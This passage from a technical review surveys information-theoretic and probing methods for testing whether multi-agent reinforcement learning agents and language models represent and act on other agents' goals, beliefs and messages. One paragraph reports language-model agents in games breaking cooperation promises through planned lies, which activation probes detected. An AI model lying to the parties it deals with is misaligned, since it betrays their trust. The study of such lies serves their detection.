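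Conditioning the mutual information on the agent's current observation leaves only the information about the partner's action that Z retains from earlier observations. For a network without memory, the true value is always zero, because Z is a function of the current observation. For a network with memory, the retained information may be about the surroundings rather than the partner. For example, an agent that remembers a target now out of sight can predict the moves of any partner heading there. Also conditioning on the full state rules out this explanation.

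A more direct test is to exchange partners between episodes. Researchers record the agent's representation with one partner, then compute what another partner's network would have done at the same moment. If the agent only forecasts from the state, its representation predicts its actual partner's action no better than that of a partner it has not met. In the example with two types, the agent's memory gives 1 bit of information beyond the state about its actual partner and none about a partner drawn at random.

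Mon-Williams and colleagues also changed the partner partway through an episode. The new partner had the opposite strengths, so a good division of work became a bad one. Soup production recovered, and the agent moved its partner to the other job. The agent's memory states also shifted towards those recorded in episodes with the second kind of partner throughout. A representation that depended only on the layout would probably not have shifted this way.

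The last control is an encoder trained without partners, or without any variety among them. Running it on the same recorded observations shows how much information a representation contains when training gave the encoder no need to tell partners apart. This baseline can be high. In the kitchens, an agent trained with a single partner still had readable information about the speeds of new partners, and more of it than agents that had trained with many partners but could not assign the jobs. The comparison should also include an untrained encoder. If it happens to map each observation to a different representation, it loses nothing, and its true I(Z; A) equals I(O; A), the most that any encoder can reach. Training then only makes the information easier for a classifier to read.

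### Transfer entropy

Mutual information has no direction, so it cannot show which of two agents responds to the other. *Transfer entropy* uses the order of events instead. From agent 1 to agent 2 it is

T(1→2) = I(A_2 now; A_1 in the past | A_2 in the past)

The transfer entropy T(1→2) measures how much agent 1's past actions improve a forecast of agent 2's next action that already uses agent 2's own past. If agent 1 moves at random and agent 2 always copies its last move, T(1→2) is positive and T(2→1) is zero. Researchers can also use agent 1's past representations instead of its actions.

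Despite its name, transfer entropy does not establish that information flows from one agent to the other. *Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) gives two counterexamples. In the first, agent 1 moves at random, and agent 2 goes right if the two agents' last moves differed and left if they matched. T(1→2) is 1 bit, yet agent 1's past alone provides no information about agent 2's next move. Only the two pasts together provide the bit, but transfer entropy assigns all of it to agent 1. In the second, a third agent applies the same rule to the last moves of two random agents. Transfer entropy from either of them to the third is zero, although together they determine its every move.

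A signal that reaches one agent before the other can also produce transfer entropy between agents that have no contact. Conditioning on the signal's past helps if researchers have recorded it. However, James and colleagues warn that conditioning can also reveal dependence that exists only in combination with the signal, so it does not simply subtract the signal's influence.

Training progress is a common cause that can make agents' actions look related when neither agent influences the other. Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, calculated transfer entropy between agents from separate training runs, which had never interacted. For each pair, they shuffled one agent's actions 200 times and checked whether the real value stood out from the shuffled ones. Such a test should give a false alarm in about 5% of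 pairs, but over the full 12,000 rounds it did so in 100% of pairs in a social dilemma and 99.95% in a coordination game. As in Yule's problem of two trending series, all the agents' actions drifted, because every agent explored less as training went on. Shuffling removed this drift from one series but left it in the other.

Papadopoulos and Psannis compared three remedies by their rates of false alarms:

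| Remedy | Social dilemma | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the first 8,000 rounds, when exploration was changing | 3.05% | 11.8% |
| Condition on training time | 5.05% | 8.55% |
| Shuffle only within short blocks of training time | 5.25% | 5.50% |

Shuffling within blocks was the only remedy that worked in both games. When the experimenters added an artificial influence of known strength to the social dilemma, shuffling within blocks detected 82.5% of the links, compared with 58.0% for conditioning on time. But in a version of the dilemma with four learners, all three remedies had false alarm rates that were too high, at 8.2% or more. Recording new episodes with frozen policies prevents the drift, but it cannot show how influence develops during training.

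### Partial information decomposition

The counterexamples of James and colleagues involve information that belongs to two sources jointly. *Partial information decomposition* tries to measure such information separately. Take the state S and the representation Z as sources of information about the teammate's action A. The decomposition has four parts: R is redundant information, which either source provides; U_S and U_Z are unique to one source; and J is synergistic information, which only the two together provide. As Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) set out in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, these parts have to satisfy

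I(S; A) = R + U_S

I(Z; A) = R + U_Z

I(S, Z; A) = R + U_S + U_Z + J

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives I(Z; A | S) = U_Z + J. Conditioning on the state removes the information about the action that Z shares with the state, but the result combines the information that only Z provides with the information that Z and the state provide only together.

If the parts of the decomposition cannot be negative, it gives clear results for the two main examples. For the encoder that identifies the favourite from the state, I(Z; A | S) is zero, so all of the encoder's information about the action is redundant with the state. For the agent that remembers only its partner's type, neither the memory nor the state is informative alone, so the whole bit is synergistic. The decomposition therefore distinguishes a common cause from a memory that helps the agent interpret the situation. By contrast,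 I(Z; A) is high in the first case and zero in the second.

Most real cases would be less clear, because there are three equations for four unknowns. Suppose I(S; A) is 0.6 bits, I(Z; A) is 0.5 and I(S, Z; A) is 0.9. Any redundancy R from 0.2 to 0.5 fits, so the information unique to the representation could be anything from 0 to 0.3 bits. Only a further definition of redundancy can fix the value of R. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus. They also collect proofs that several desirable properties of a definition cannot all hold at once. The original definition, from 2010, oddly counts 1 bit as redundant when the sources are two independent coin tosses and the target is the pair of results, although neither toss provides any information about the other.

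There is no agreed way to estimate the decomposition for continuous data, including continuous representations, which is partly why Papadopoulos and Psannis left it out of their study. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) proposes using the agents' behaviour as the sources and the team's performance as the target, which would show how much of the performance depends on combinations of agents. This is harder with larger teams, because the number of parts in the decomposition grows from 4 with two agents to 18 with three, 166 with four and 7,579 with five.

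## Reading other agents' goals from hidden layers with probes

Jin and colleagues measured an encoder that they had trained with labels for teammates' actions. To test whether a network can gain information about teammates just by learning to cooperate, researchers have to examine agents trained only on reward. They usually do this with a *probe*, a small classifier trained afterwards to predict a chosen fact, such as a teammate's goal, from one layer of the frozen network.

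### Three agents and three targets

In an early study of this kind, *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three agents in cooperative navigation using MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), an algorithm Lowe and colleagues introduced in 2017. During training, MADDPG gives each agent a critic, a second network that evaluates the agent's choices using every agent's observations and actions. The policy network learns from these evaluations and is not directly rewarded for predicting teammates. After training, it acts without the critic, using only the 14 numbers in the agent's own observation.

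Each policy network had two hidden layers of 128 units. After 100,000 training episodes, the experimenters recorded 4,000 more. They used these to train linear probes to predict, from one agent's network, which target each agent would cover at the end of the episode. A linear probe scores each target with a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer, then turns the scores into probabilities. The experimenters trained a separate probe for each of the 25 time steps and kept a quarter of the episodes as test data.

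Probes trained on the first hidden layer identified a teammate's final target with 50 to 70% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Probes trained on the observation or the second hidden layer were less accurate, and those trained on the action did no better than chance. The first-layer probes beat chance from the first time step, and their accuracy rose during the episode.

At each step, these probes read a forecast based on the current layout. They cannot have relied on recognising a teammate's movement, because the observation contains teammates' positions but not their velocities, and the network has no memory. The forecast probably works because agents tend to go to nearby targets.

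The chance result for actions is weak evidence that agents ignore their teammates' targets. An action is a push in some direction, and the targets start at random positions, so a push to the left doesn't reveal which numbered target lies on the left. Even if an agent always avoided its teammates' targets, a probe given only its actions might do no better than chance at identifying those targets.

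Accuracy can be converted into a minimum amount of mutual information. If the three targets are equally likely and the probe's error rate is e, then

I(Z; A) ≥ log₂ 3 − h(e) − e

where A is the teammate's final target and h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. An accuracy of 50% guarantees only 0.08 bits, and 70% guarantees 0.40, out of a possible 1.58. The true values may be higher, because a linear probe can miss information and because the formula uses only its best guess, not its probabilities.

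### How a layer can be easier to read than its input

The data processing inequality implies that the first hidden layer cannot contain more information about a teammate than the observation does. The probes still recover more of this information from the hidden layer than from the observation, because a linear probe can use only some of the information in its input.

Suppose a red and a blue target lie at opposite ends of a line, and a teammate always goes to the nearer one. Let s be 1 if red is on the right and −1 if it is on the left, and let x be 1 if the teammate starts on the right and −1 if it starts on the left. The four cases are equally likely:

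| Red target (s) | Teammate (x) | Teammate's choice | Size of s + x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (1) | Right (1) | Red | 2 |
| Right (1) | Left (−1) | Blue | 0 |
| Left (−1) | Right (1) | Blue | 0 |
| Left (−1) | Left (−1) | Red | 2 |

Together, s and x determine the choice, so they have 1 bit of mutual information with it. But the choice depends on whether the two numbers match, and a weighted sum cannot express that. The linear probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives each target a probability of 50% in every case. A hidden layer can compute the absolute value of s + x with two ReLU units, one active when the sum is positive and the other when it is negative. A linear probe on that layer can predict every choice, although the mutual information is still 1 bit.

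Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a quantity that captures this difference. Choose a family V of classifiers, such as all linear ones. Let H_V(A | Z) be the lowest average cross-entropy that any classifier in the family can reach when it receives Z, and let H_V(A) be the lowest it can reach without any input. The *usable information* is

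I_V(Z → A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A | Z)

If V contains every possible classifier, usable information equals mutual information. With only linear classifiers in V, the input in the example has 0 bits of usable information and the hidden layer has 1 bit. Usable information therefore does not obey the data processing inequality, because computation can create it. Xu and colleagues compare this to decryption. An intercepted message has the same mutual information with the enemy's plans before and after decryption, since someone with unlimited computing power could break the code, but most readers can use only the decrypted version.

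Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. For simple families of classifiers, Xu and colleagues proved that the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples, while guaranteeing that mutual information is large can take exponentially many samples. But usable information depends on the chosen family, so a value means little unless the researcher names the family.

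Mutual information, by contrast, does not depend on how a representation is arranged. *Conditional probing* gives an extreme example. A code that assigns every sentence its own arbitrary integer has at least as much mutual information with any property of the sentence as the representation in the language model BERT does.

A rising estimate may therefore mean only that the information has become easier to extract. If an encoder loses nothing relevant and the teammates' behaviour stays the same, the true mutual information is constant. An estimate from MINE could still rise, because its scoring network is limited in size and training and may do better as the representation becomes more orderly. Jin and colleagues' published curves could partly reflect this. The same would apply to the linear probes that Poupart and colleagues suggest using to monitor when each agent's capabilities appear or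 disappear during training.

Easier extraction may be the more relevant change for claims about agents, because the later layers of an agent's network are also limited and must use the representation as it is.

### When each agent has its own role

Matiisen and colleagues did not obtain their main probing results from agents trained with the standard algorithm, because those agents had settled into roles. In one training run, 48% of episodes ended with one agent on each target. In those episodes, the agents divided the targets as follows:

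| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 74% | 25% | 1% | 0.89 |
| Agent 2 | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0.81 |
| Agent 3 | 1% | 0% | 99% | 0.08 |

Agent 3 chooses target 3 in 99% of cases, so a probe can reach 99% accuracy by always answering "target 3", without using the representation. Because the choice is so predictable, its entropy is low, and no representation can have more than 0.08 bits of information about it. When the targets are equally likely, a probe with 50% accuracy is enough to guarantee about that much information.

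The convention already determines where Agent 3 goes, so its teammates have almost nothing to learn about it. Low mutual information here therefore does not imply poor coordination.

A convention can also make mutual information high even if no agent models the others. Only three assignments of agents to targets fit the table: agents 1, 2 and 3 take targets 1, 2 and 3 (74%), targets 2, 1 and 3 (25%), or targets 3, 2 and 1 (1%). Agent 1's target therefore determines agent 2's in these episodes. If agent 1's network represented only agent 1's target, it would still contain the full 0.81 bits of information about agent 2's target.

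Matiisen and colleagues tested whether each agent could adapt by pairing it with two partners that always went straight to fixed targets, leaving one target free. Agent 3 completed the task in 78% of episodes when target 3 was free, but in only 5% when target 1 was free and 2% when target 2 was. Agents 1 and 2 succeeded in only 3% and 2% of episodes when target 3 was free. Each agent observed the free target and both partners throughout, so missing input did not cause the failures.

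Each agent receives its teammates' positions in a fixed order. A network can therefore learn from a teammate's place on the list, rather than from its position, that the teammate goes to target 3. The experimenters removed this shortcut by shuffling the order of the agents in every episode. Across five training runs, shuffled agents succeeded about equally often with one another and with the fixed partners. The 50 to 70% accuracy comes from the shuffled agents because they had also lost their strong preferences for particular targets.

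Two other changes had mixed results. Giving all the agents one shared network made them perform much worse with one another but better with the fixed partners. Training several alternative policies for each agent improved results among trained agents but did not close the gap. The agents in Jin and colleagues' experiment share a policy, so they cannot develop fixed roles of this kind, but they can still share habits about which target to choose in a given layout.

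The standard agents had adapted to familiar partners, and their success as a team did not show how little of it would carry over to unfamiliar ones. Failing the test is stronger evidence of inflexibility than passing is of understanding, because the fixed partners never gave way or changed direction. An agent could pass by heading for whichever target the others were not approaching, without a model of how either partner chose.

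### Random labels

A probe can learn a task itself, with little help from the representation. Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposed training the same kind of probe on random labels for comparison. In their work on language, each word had the same random part of speech wherever it occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random labels. Linear probes were more selective than larger probes with similar accuracy.

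*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* criticises this control because the random task is unlike the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in the random task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels fell substantially when an untrained network replaced the trained language model. Accuracy on the random task therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, so subtracting it does not isolate what the probe learned by itself.

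The random labels should preserve each agent's habits to control for roles. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for language models. Its probes distinguish successful from failed hidden states at various positions, and some positions have higher success rates than others. The control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so each position keeps its success rate. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

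The equivalent for agents is to shuffle each agent's final targets between episodes. A probe for agent 3 would then score about 99% on both the real and the shuffled labels, so its selectivity would be close to zero. If the random labels were instead spread evenly over the three targets, the control would score about 33%, and the same useless probe would appear to have a selectivity of 66 points.

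### Untrained networks and the input

Even a layer with random weights combines its inputs nonlinearly. In the example with the red and blue targets, a large enough layer of random ReLU units would let a linear probe predict every choice. Matiisen and colleagues compared the hidden layers with the observation, the action and random noise, but not with an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of the first layer's advantage over the observation came from training.

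The random numbers that Mon-Williams and colleagues used as a baseline are also easy to beat, because they contain no information about the partner. The memory of an untrained recurrent network would be a harder baseline, because it would retain some information about what the agent had observed.

Comparing a layer with its input can also mislead. A hidden layer that contains only what a linear probe could not read from the input may score lower than the input and appear to have learned nothing. The conditional method described earlier avoids this by giving the input to both probes. *Conditional probing* tested both comparisons on ELMo, an early language model. Subtracting the input's score from each layer's gave 0.20 bits about parts of speech for the first layer above the input and 0.16 for the second. When both probes received the input, the layers added 0.22 and 0.20 bits. About half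 of the second layer's apparent loss relative to the first was therefore information still available in the input. This could also explain part of the second layer's lower accuracy in Matiisen and colleagues' agents.

The probe comparison also needs to control for the agent's own plan. When three agents end on three different targets, knowing one agent's target rules out an option for each of the others, which is enough for 50% accuracy. The probes read an agent's own final target more accurately than its teammates', so part of the 50 to 70% accuracy on teammates' targets may come from the agent's representation of its own target. Giving both probes the agent's own final target would show how much information about the teammate remains after accounting for it.

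When agents are built on language models, the prompt text may already reveal the intention a probe is looking for. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) probed for an agent's own intention in rounds where it had promised to cooperate. Some of the broken promises were planned lies, and in others the game had randomly reversed an honest choice. The score was the chance that a classifier ranked a random planned lie above a random reversal, so guessing would score 0.5. A classifier scored 1.00 using the network's activations, 0.76 using details of the prompt and 0.65 using the agent's message. However, only 25 of the 1,261 rounds were reversals, and the activation classifier scored 0.39 with shuffled labels, when about 0.5 would be expected, which gives an idea of how noisy the scores are.

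### Recent probes of agents among others

The largest recent test concerns driving. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, trained policies on recorded traffic scenes, some by imitating human drivers and some by reinforcement learning. They divided the area around the car into 64 cells and trained linear probes to predict which cell another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. The score was macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare cells as much weight as common ones. For each policy, they subtracted the score of a probe on the raw input. The results for reinforcement learning were:

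| Training scenes | Reached goal | Hit another vehicle | Gain over input, 1 second ahead | Gain over input, 4 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49.1% | 9.1% | 0.049 | 0.057 |
| 500 | 74.3% | 6.9% | 0.067 | 0.062 |
| 1,000 | 87.5% | 6.0% | 0.073 | 0.068 |
| 5,000 | 86.1% | 4.0% | 0.064 | 0.051 |
| 10,000 | 98.9% | 2.3% | 0.056 | −0.008 |

Both gains rose up to 1,000 scenes and then fell, while collisions kept declining. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the network came to concentrate on its own plan. They also note that the probe on the raw input did better for these policies than for the imitators, perhaps because vehicles that learn to drive among copies of themselves become more predictable. Because the gain is a difference between two scores, more predictable traffic could shrink it even if the representation got no worse.

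For the imitating policies, information and performance did improve together. Between 100 and 10,000 scenes, their gain at one second rose from 0.020 to 0.070, while collisions fell from 18.3% to 7.3%. With 80,000 scenes, the gain was slightly lower, at 0.061, and collisions were unchanged. Whether representations of others improve with performance thus seems to depend on how the agents learn. The information was also limited, as the imitators' macro F1 never reached 0.1 for other vehicles but exceeded 0.5 for the car's own future position.

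Jeon and colleagues also found that, before collisions, the probes' predictions shifted clearly towards the area around the car only in the last second, which was too late to avoid the crash. Averaging accuracy or mutual information over all recorded moments would hide this late shift.

As in cooperative navigation, an earlier layer of the imitating policies was better than a later one for predicting others. With enough training data, the later layer was better for predicting the car's own position one second ahead. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) found a related pattern in a network trained to predict the behaviour of agents in a grid world. Linear probes could read the agents' subgoals, which the training data did not label, but the accuracy of probes near the output layer declined after long training. Measuring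 only one layer, particularly one near the output, may therefore underestimate how much information the network contains about others.

Training on reward alone does not always make such information readable. The agents in *SkyNet* (2026) play a card game in which some cards lie face down. Linear probes were used to predict the total of the opponent's hidden cards, with data from 44,179 decisions in 150 games. The results were measured by R², the share of the variation that a prediction explains, which Xu and colleagues showed is closely related to usable information for linear regression. R² was 0.168 for an agent with extra training on beliefs about the game and not positive for the baseline without that training. It is unclear how much any player could know about the hidden cards, so 0.168 may be closer to the maximum than it looks.

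Mon-Williams and colleagues' results are more favourable to learning from reward. Besides the agents whose memory they probed, they trained "blind" ones that could see only their own grid cell, not their partner. Partners differed in how often they acted at random. Blind agents trained with varied partners delivered 9.43 soups per episode with new ones, compared with 5.8 for those trained with a single partner and 1.08 for those without memory. The researchers conclude that the blind agents modelled their partners. But these figures measure performance, and a general strategy that tolerates bad partners could also explain some of the advantage.

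### Others' beliefs in language models

Probes for actions and goals don't test whether a network represents another agent's false beliefs. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) tests this in language models using short stories. In one, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a co-worker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in the first version and misses it in the second. The model then reads a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", which is true in both versions but matches Noor's belief only in the first.

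They trained separate linear probes on each attention head of Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Attention heads move information between positions in a text. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Most did no better than chance at predicting whether Noor believed it, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

This task has the same structure as the example with red and blue targets. The statement matches Noor's belief if it is true and Noor saw the swap, or if it is false and Noor did not see it. A linear probe cannot combine these two facts by itself, so these heads must already contain some combination of them.

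*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to models that process video as well as text. In its grid world, two agents move between three rooms, and a closed door blocks an agent's view. Many heads, from the middle layers onwards, separated correct from incorrect statements about an agent's beliefs. The probes used data from only 148 samples, a quarter of them for validation. If the probes for a thousand heads made independent random predictions on 37 yes-or-no items, the best would be right about 76% of the time. Researchers who pick the best heads should therefore test them again on new stories. Chance is a less likely explanation for high accuracy across many heads.

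Surface cues in the text are another possible explanation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes evidence that models' representations of the facts are fairly stable, while their representations of others' beliefs change with prompt variations that should not matter. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) asked a small model what one character thinks another believes about an object's colour. The model was right 94% of the time when the text mentioned a single colour, but only 28% of the time when it mentioned two. The high score can come from repeating the only colour mentioned, which, like the constant guess about agent 3, requires no representation of anyone's belief.

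Steele and colleagues used larger models and texts that ruled out such shortcuts, and swapped small parts of the internal state between texts. One part held the colour a character believed an object to be. Changing it altered answers about reality almost as much as answers about belief, with 89 to 95% of the effect carrying over. A separate part determined whether the model answered from the character's belief or from reality. A probe on the first part could therefore read what a character believes, even though nothing there marks the colour as a belief.

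The computation behind these answers may not be specific to minds either. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, compared three tasks in which a record goes out of date: a character misses a change, a photograph shows a scene before it changed, or a Python program copies a list and then alters the original. They replaced the output of each of the 1,920 attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one at a time, and measured how far the answer shifted. Much the same heads mattered in all three tasks. Across heads, the effects for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with those for photographs and at 0.87 with those for code.

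They then shifted the outputs of 22 of the heads that mattered for beliefs in the direction that distinguishes an outdated record from a current one. On stories about beliefs, a direction computed from photographs changed the answers slightly more than one computed from beliefs. A probe on such heads may therefore detect that a record no longer matches the world, whether or not the record is someone's belief. But the overlap was partial. In the code task, the direction computed from beliefs had 36% of the effect of the one computed from code, and Sahin and colleagues leave open that the model also has computations specific to beliefs. To tell whether a probe detects beliefs or any outdated record, a study needs a control task with outdated records that are not anyone's belief.

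## Testing whether an agent uses what it represents

An agent may not use the information that a probe finds in its network, because later layers can ignore part of their input. If the next layer computes weighted sums of the numbers in Z, any change to Z that leaves those sums the same has no effect on the agent's choice. An encoder could represent a teammate's target entirely through changes of this kind.

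Recordings of ordinary behaviour often cannot show whether an agent uses what it represents. Suppose there are two agents and two targets, and each agent always starts nearer to a different target. Agent 1's network has one unit that represents the target nearest to agent 1 and another that represents the target agent 2 is heading for. Agent 1 behaves the same whether its rule is to go to the nearest target or to avoid agent 2's target. Mutual information, probe accuracy and reward are also the same under both rules. To tell the rules apart, an experimenter has to perform an *intervention*, which here means changing only the second unit and checking whether agent 1 chooses a different target.

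### Informative messages with little effect

In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) used agents that could send messages to show that information can be present without agents using it. Pairs of agents played matrix games, in which a table gives each agent's reward for every combination of their actions. In each round, both agents saw both reward tables, sent each other one message, and then acted at the same time. Sending a message did not change the rewards. They drew new tables at random every round because agents that always played the same game settled on fixed actions and never learned to signal.

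They measured *speaker consistency*, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. In games with two actions per agent, it was 0.202 nats, compared with 0.001 nats for random messages. The 0.202 nats is slightly more than the mutual information in the two-target table, where one unit predicts the action with 80% accuracy. The agents appeared to have learned to announce their intentions.

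To check this, the experimenters trained new agents and replaced every message with a random one before the other agent received it. These messages could not influence anyone, yet speaker consistency was almost the same:

| Training condition | 2 by 2 games | 4 by 4 games | 8 by 8 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Messages scrambled on the way | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
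| Message weights left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for acting and messaging | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Scrambling the messages did not noticeably lower the reward either. In the smallest games, agents earned 1.43 per round with normal messages and 1.42 with scrambled ones.

The cause was a shared layer of hidden units, from which each agent's network computed both its action and its message as weighted sums. For the agent to choose actions well, training had to make situations that called for different actions easy to separate in this layer. Almost any other weighted sums of the same units, even with random weights, would then differ between those situations. This explains why untrained message weights produced nearly as much speaker consistency as trained ones. With separate networks, most of the dependence disappeared, although 0.124 nats remained in the middle-sized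 games.

Even an accidental signal could be useful to the agent that receives it. Lowe and colleagues therefore trained probes to predict the opponent's action, with and without the opponent's message. Leaving out the message did not significantly reduce accuracy, whether the probe used the network's input or its last hidden layer. The reward tables already contained most of the information the message could add. The pattern also held in repeated games where agents remembered the previous five rounds. In the smallest of these games, speaker consistency was 0.169 nats with normal messages, 0.195 with scrambled ones and 0.016 with separate networks.

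### Signalling, listening and causal influence

Lowe and colleagues call it *positive signalling* when an agent's messages depend statistically on its observations or actions. *Positive listening* means that at least one message makes the receiver behave differently than a blank message would. Speaker consistency measures signalling only. To measure listening, they proposed the *causal influence of communication* (CIC). Its one-step version works as follows:

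1. Generate a new game and hold fixed everything the listener observes except the message.
2. For each possible message m, compute the probability p(m) that the sender would send it.
3. Give the listener each message in turn, and record the probability p(a | m) of each of its actions.
4. Average over the messages: p(a) = Σ_m p(m) p(a | m).
5. Compute Σ_m Σ_a p(m) p(a | m) ln( p(a | m) / p(a) ).
6. Average the result over many games.

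If a sender uses two messages equally often, and the listener goes left with probability 0.8 after one and 0.2 after the other, step 5 gives 0.193 nats. The calculation is the same as in the two-target table, but here the experimenter imposed the messages, so only they can explain the difference in the listener's behaviour.

The CIC also needs to be computed separately for each game, because the best response to a message can differ between games. In half of the games, the rewards might reverse the listener's best response, so that it goes right after the message that otherwise sends it left. The mutual information between messages and actions is then zero if researchers pool all the games, but the CIC is still 0.193 nats. An older measure, instantaneous coordination, pools games in this way, so it would not detect that this listener uses the messages.

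In the experiment, CIC was within 2% of its minimum in 89.3% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest. The formula gives zero when messages have no effect, but the paper's minimum values are ln 4, ln 6 and ln 10, the natural logs of the numbers of possible messages, so the published figures seem to include a constant. Subtracting it gives an average influence of about 0.02 nats in the smallest games and practically zero in the largest.

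CIC can also miss listening. If a sender always sends the same message, CIC is zero, even if the listener would respond to a different one. The one-step version doesn't measure effects on later actions. In games with memory, experimenters also have to hold the history fixed, because earlier moves can affect both the message and the response.

A quicker check is to look at the weights that connect the message to the listener's first layer. If they are all zero, the listener cannot be using the message, but nonzero weights do not show that it is. In these experiments, the message weights were about as large as those for the reward tables, although the messages had little effect.

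The same distinction arises in research on language models. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), language models play games and send each other numbers. The study measures the mutual information between a receiver's action and the most frequent symbol in the message it received, then compares this with the value obtained when messages are swapped between runs. The dependence was significant in 28 of 117 tests with messages from agents and in 3 of 53 tests with random noise, the latter being about the rate expected by chance. This is evidence of listening, but weaker evidence than CIC would give, because in repeated games, for example, the message and the action could both depend on earlier rounds.

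Experimenters can intervene on actions as well as messages. Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, carry out the agents' chosen actions one at a time and measure how each changes the entropy of the teammates' policies. In their example, one agent steps on a key that opens a lock, and its teammate becomes more certain to take the opened path. The method needs only the policies, not the reward. But the teammate is responding to the open path, so it could show this effect without representing the other agent.

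### What the message experiment implies for Z

Like speaker consistency, I(Z_i; A_j) is computed from recordings of ordinary play, and both can be high for reasons unrelated to whether an agent uses the information. In the matrix games, speaker consistency was high because of a shared layer. In IBORM, I(Z_i; A_j) could be high because the loss directly rewards information about teammates' actions. An agent does the equivalent of listening when this information affects its own choice.

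The analogy is limited because a listener in the matrix games could ignore messages, since it had the reward tables, while IBORM's decision network gets information about teammates only from z. Which information in z the network uses is therefore a more important question than whether it uses z at all.

A message is also easier to manipulate than z. It takes one of a few values, and an experimenter can replace it without changing anything else the listener receives. The 16 numbers in z aren't limited to a few values, and each may reflect the teammate's choice and position and the layout of the targets at once. The main difficulty in testing z is changing one piece of information without changing the rest.

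### Replacing a message instead of deleting it

The obvious test is to delete the information and see whether performance falls. Lowe and colleagues advise against setting messages to zero after training, because a network may fail on this unfamiliar input even if the messages were useless. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, add that a message channel gives the network extra capacity, which may help it learn even if the agents never communicate through it.

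Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, show how much a better comparison can reveal. In their experiments, one language model works on a maths problem and passes its internal numbers, rather than text, to another model that gives the final answer. They compared the real message both with no message and with a message the sender had produced for a different problem. The second replacement has a normal form but the wrong content. The effects on accuracy, in percentage points, were:

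| Model size and test | Effect of a message from another problem | Further effect of the right content | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, school maths | −6.17 | +5.17 | −1.00 |
| 8 billion parameters, school maths | +3.96 | −2.29 | +1.67 |
| 4 billion parameters, competition maths | +8.33 | +6.67 | +15.00 |
| 8 billion parameters, competition maths | +8.13 | +1.88 | +10.00 |

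In the first row, receiving any message hurt the model, but the right content made up for most of the damage, so removing the message would have suggested that it hardly mattered. In the last row, most of the benefit came from receiving a message at all, whatever problem it was about. The tests used only 40 to 100 problems each, so the smaller effects are uncertain. With the smaller model, the 95% interval for the effect of the right content excluded zero on both tests.

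Zhang and Emu also found that a large change in the receiver's predictions did not necessarily improve its answers. A test of z should therefore measure the agent's choices and its reward separately.

### Shared activity in mice and artificial agents

The best-known intervention on representations in interacting agents started from recordings of mouse brains. In *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (*Nature*, 2025), Zhang, Phi and colleagues simultaneously recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two freely interacting mice and looked for patterns of activity that rose and fell together in the two brains.

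Their method, partial least squares correlation, assigns a weight to every neuron in each mouse. Let X and Y be the two mice's recordings, with a row for each moment and a column for each neuron. The method finds lists of weights w and u, each scaled to length 1, that maximise the covariance between Xw and Yu. This pair is the first shared dimension. It then repeats the search, using only weights at right angles to those already found. To rule out chance, the researchers shifted one recording in time by 10,000 random amounts and kept only dimensions that clearly exceeded the shifted results.

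The mice had several shared dimensions when they interacted, but none passed the test when a divider separated them. Shared dimensions accounted for about 30% of the variance in the activity of GABAergic neurons, which mostly inhibit other neurons, but only about 5% in glutamatergic neurons, which mostly excite them.

Zhang and colleagues then applied the method to artificial agents. On a 10 by 10 grid, an explorer tried to reach new tiles while a chaser tried to collide with it. Each agent could see its partner only within a 7 by 7 window, and each had its own recurrent network of 256 units. The researchers trained ten pairs from different seeds. For comparison, they trained "non-social" pairs that earned rewards for new tiles but not for collisions or for keeping the partner in view.

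The social chasers learned to follow the explorer, while non-social agents collided about as often as untrained ones. After training, social pairs had significantly more shared dimensions. Non-social agents had almost none, even when the experimenters let them see the whole grid, so similar input was not enough to produce shared dimensions. The social agents' networks also contained readable information about whether the partner was approaching or escaping, and non-social networks did not. The more strongly a chaser's activity reflected the explorer's behaviour, the more often it collided with the explorer.

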